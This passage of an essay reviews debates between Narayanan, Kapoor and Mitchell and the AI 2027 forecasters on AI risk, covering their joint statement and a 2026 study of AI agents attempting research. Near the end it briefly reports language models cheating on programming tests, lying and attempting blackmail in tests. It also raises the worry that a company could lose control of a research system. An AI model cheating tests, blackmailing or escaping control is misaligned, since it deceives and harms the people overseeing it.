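Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands by restricting who can build or release it. They defended this view against the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Thompson accepted their account of the economy but thought AI's dangers might justify stopping companies from selling some products.

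They compare this policy to nuclear non-proliferation, which has needed decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent. They think models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To maintain that gap, a government would have to license models, restrict open ones and perhaps control what researchers publish. If someone then found a cheaper way to train a model, the whole defence could fail at once.

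They would rather spend the money on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Programs that search software for security flaws have been far better at it than unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them too, and software became safer. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

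Resilience would also help against a hostile AI, since secure software makes a hospital harder to hack whether the attacker is a person or an AI. But resilience takes time to build, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt anything. They also admit that the American government is bad at the patient policymaking their plan requires. A reader in Argentina commented under the AI as Normal Technology essay that its argument is less reassuring in countries with less capable institutions.

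### Replies from the other side

The longest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote for the AI Futures Project. He disputes six of their claims, including that control without alignment is enough and that society should give "speculative" risks low priority. He also thanks them for putting so much effort into engaging.

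One dispute was about the limits of human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander answered that human brains evolved on the African savanna, where skill in forecasting contests was not needed, so there was no reason to think people were near the best possible score. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their premise, because they used "human ability" to mean what people can do with training, data and tools, including AI tools.

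They were right that he had answered a different claim. But his objection still holds, because a person using a tool may eventually add nothing to what the tool can do alone. Teams of a human chess player and a computer beat computers playing alone until the computers became so strong that the human was no help.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they thought both sides would keep talking past each other. They preferred moderated conversations and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year.

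Other writers objected to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, on LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first without resembling those of earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the advanced systems Narayanan and Kapoor imagine sound a lot like general AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would have been more accurate, though it would not have made the contrast with superintelligence clear.

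A German-speaking reader asked what could refute the thesis if both fast and slow adoption counted as normal. The guide makes this worry worse, since its authors write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis. But they also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves, and they gave a clearer condition in the joint statement they published two months later.

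### The joint statement

In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was also there, drafted a statement, which the two teams revised. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, "strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well, and faster and more cheaply.

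| What both teams accept | Where they still differ |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI | The *AI 2027* team thinks this may stop being true somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within ten years would not be normal | The *AI 2027* team thinks it more likely than not; the critics think building it needs slow feedback from the real world |
| AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much those scores reveal about real work |
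| In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | How long such failures will last |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far bigger follows quickly |
| Alignment is unsolved and must not be the only defence | Whether other defences can hold against superhuman AI |
| AI should not control critical systems now | The *AI 2027* team might allow it later, with strong proof of safety |
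| Companies should accept audits and publish their safety measures | None stated |
| Governments need more technical expertise | None stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| A secret, rapid jump in AI abilities would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would cause one |

The second row is an important concession. The critics write that if strong AGI arrives and people deploy it within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. They don't expect this, but they have given others a way to check whether they are wrong.

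Much of the agreement was easier to reach than it looks, because it covers a period in which both sides expected little to happen. Both sides also agreed that AI would probably not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the OpenAI model's geometry result suggests that both may have been too cautious.

The *AI 2027* team did move towards the critics' view of timing. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, while Lifland's and Larsen's was 2031. By November, Kokotajlo's was 2030, Lifland's 2035 and Larsen's 2033. But the team attributes this to events and to improvements in its forecasting model, not to the debates. Kokotajlo did concede, in a podcast with one of the critics, that although his 2021 predictions about AI's technical progress had been remarkably accurate, those about its social effects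 had mostly been wrong.

Each team borrowed some of the other's language. The critics discussed the future using the term "strong AGI", although they doubt that a lab can build it and think it depends on a system's surroundings as well as the system itself. The *AI 2027* team used "normal technology" to describe its own forecast. That phrase had already spread well beyond AI safety. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site for legal scholars, thought it could become as popular a slogan as "Code is Law".

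### Six days to write a paper

A reader of the joint statement asked the *AI 2027* team what would happen if AI did 60–70% of the tasks in AI research but people still had to supply the creative ideas. If the remaining work took people 30% of the original time, research could become at most about 3.3 times faster.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something close to this. Narayanan, also an author, conceived the project with Kapoor. The team gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished conference papers, and the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about controlling a language model's personality traits, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data has become less accurate. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and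 further credit for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but they scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

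The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such approach could work. AI reviewers told the agents about many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A repeat of the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days but produced a similarly weak paper.

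Before the experiments, the team asked 12 collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but that didn't happen.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers had already answered the questions their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model. It also isn't clear how much AI progress depends on this kind of research, since companies may be able to make a lot of progress by improving systems against fixed measures of success. The result counts against the idea that AI could already run AI research alone in mid-2026, but it is weak evidence about 2028.

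Kirgis and colleagues are unusually open about their own position. They write that some of the core team are known for thinking that a runaway superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, and that this view could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They published the reviews and many of the logs, and invited people who disagree to work with them on the next study.

### What changed in 2026

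Narayanan and Kapoor's main beliefs have not visibly changed, but they now spend more time on the AI risk community's questions. In the 2025 guide, they explained that they had said little about self-improving AI because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence. A year later, they were running experiments on whether AI could do AI research. They chose to measure the ability that matters most to the people they disagree with, though they might say they are measuring the present, as they always wanted to.

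They named the project CRUX, which stands for "Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations", according to AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. The forecasters and many people on LessWrong also use "crux" as a term. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method in May. Its 18 authors include Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and Cozmin Ududec of Britain's AI Security Institute.

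Some of the funding also comes from the community. Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark* records a grant of $863,143 for a project led by Narayanan, under the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt Sciences also helped fund the 2026 study.

Under a strict reading of the definition, this funding makes them partly insiders. But Narayanan's job does not depend on the grants, and they write for economists, lawyers, officials and business managers as well as AI researchers. They are also finishing a book for general readers, due in 2027. If the grants stopped, they would have to give up some expensive experiments, but most of their audience would remain.

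### Whether they have met the strongest arguments

Narayanan and Kapoor have repeatedly debated the *AI 2027* team and then written a statement with them. An insider might say that the two are still unconvinced because they have heard only weak versions of the case, but that is hard to believe after so much contact. The joint statement is also better evidence of understanding than most critics can offer, because the *AI 2027* team signed its description of their views. Each team may have written its own half, though, which would make the statement weaker evidence.

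A fairer complaint is that they have heard the strongest arguments but left some mostly unanswered. They dismissed self-improving AI in a few sentences, arguing that the main obstacles lie outside the technology. That answers the claim that AI will soon transform the economy, but it does less to answer the worry that an AI company could lose control of a system it was using only for its own research. The joint statement calls for openness in response to that possibility, but it doesn't explain why ordinary controls would be enough.

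### Melanie Mitchell and the literal-minded machine

Mitchell mainly objects to the idea of a machine that is far more intelligent than people but follows a goal rigidly. In a 2019 article for *The New York Times*, she discussed Stuart Russell's example of a system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its old level and decides to get rid of all humans. She doubted that anything could be so clever and have so little common sense. Human intelligence includes emotions, social life and a sense of what others mean, and she thought a machine might need something similar before it could be generally intelligent.

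In her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell extends the argument to vocabulary. She warns against "wishful mnemonics", an older term for words such as "learn" and "understand" that make a program sound more human than it is. A critic this wary of the field's words is less likely to absorb an assumption by repeating them, though she may also reject words that turn out to be useful.

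Rohin Shah reviewed the 2019 article in his Alignment Newsletter and found every sentence reasonable except the title. He thought Mitchell had not argued for its claim that we shouldn't be scared of superintelligent AI. He pointed out that even if nobody ever builds a ruthless maximiser, people could still build something more intelligent than themselves, and human intelligence has not been good for gorillas. So at least one insider read Mitchell carefully and disagreed mainly with her conclusion.

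Mitchell debated Russell on a podcast in 2021. In June 2023 she joined Yann LeCun at the Munk Debate in Toronto, against Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, on whether AI poses an existential threat. There she called the idea of a literal-minded superintelligent machine the fallacy of "dumb superintelligence". Mitchell's side won because the debate is decided by which side gains votes, but 64% of the audience still thought AI was an existential threat, down from 67% before the debate.

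The usual reply to Mitchell's objection is that a machine could understand exactly what people meant and still pursue something else. Seth Herd, writing on LessWrong later that year, thought Mitchell was partly right, because developers might be able to use a system's understanding of their wishes to set its goals. Evidence from language models supports both sides. They are much better at grasping what people mean than the old thought experiments assumed, but some have cheated on programming tests they understood well enough. The cheating makes Mitchell's objection less reassuring, though no one has yet shown that a far more intelligent system could have values as crude as those in Russell's example.

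In a 2025 column for *Science*, Mitchell considered models that had lied or attempted blackmail in tests. She attributed this behavior to their training, which teaches them to play roles found in human writing and to give answers people like, and saw no need to assume that they had intentions of their own. She may be right about the cause, but a model can still send a blackmail email while playing a role. That December, in a talk at the NeurIPS conference, she urged AI researchers to learn from how psychologists test babies and animals, who can't explain what they are thinking.

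Mitchell has kept more distance from the community than Narayanan and Kapoor have. She mostly argues with insiders on stage or in print, then returns to questions from cognitive science. This takes less time and lets her engage on her own terms. But a stage debate gives neither side much chance to correct the other's account of its views. She also has no equivalent of the statement that the *AI 2027* team signed.
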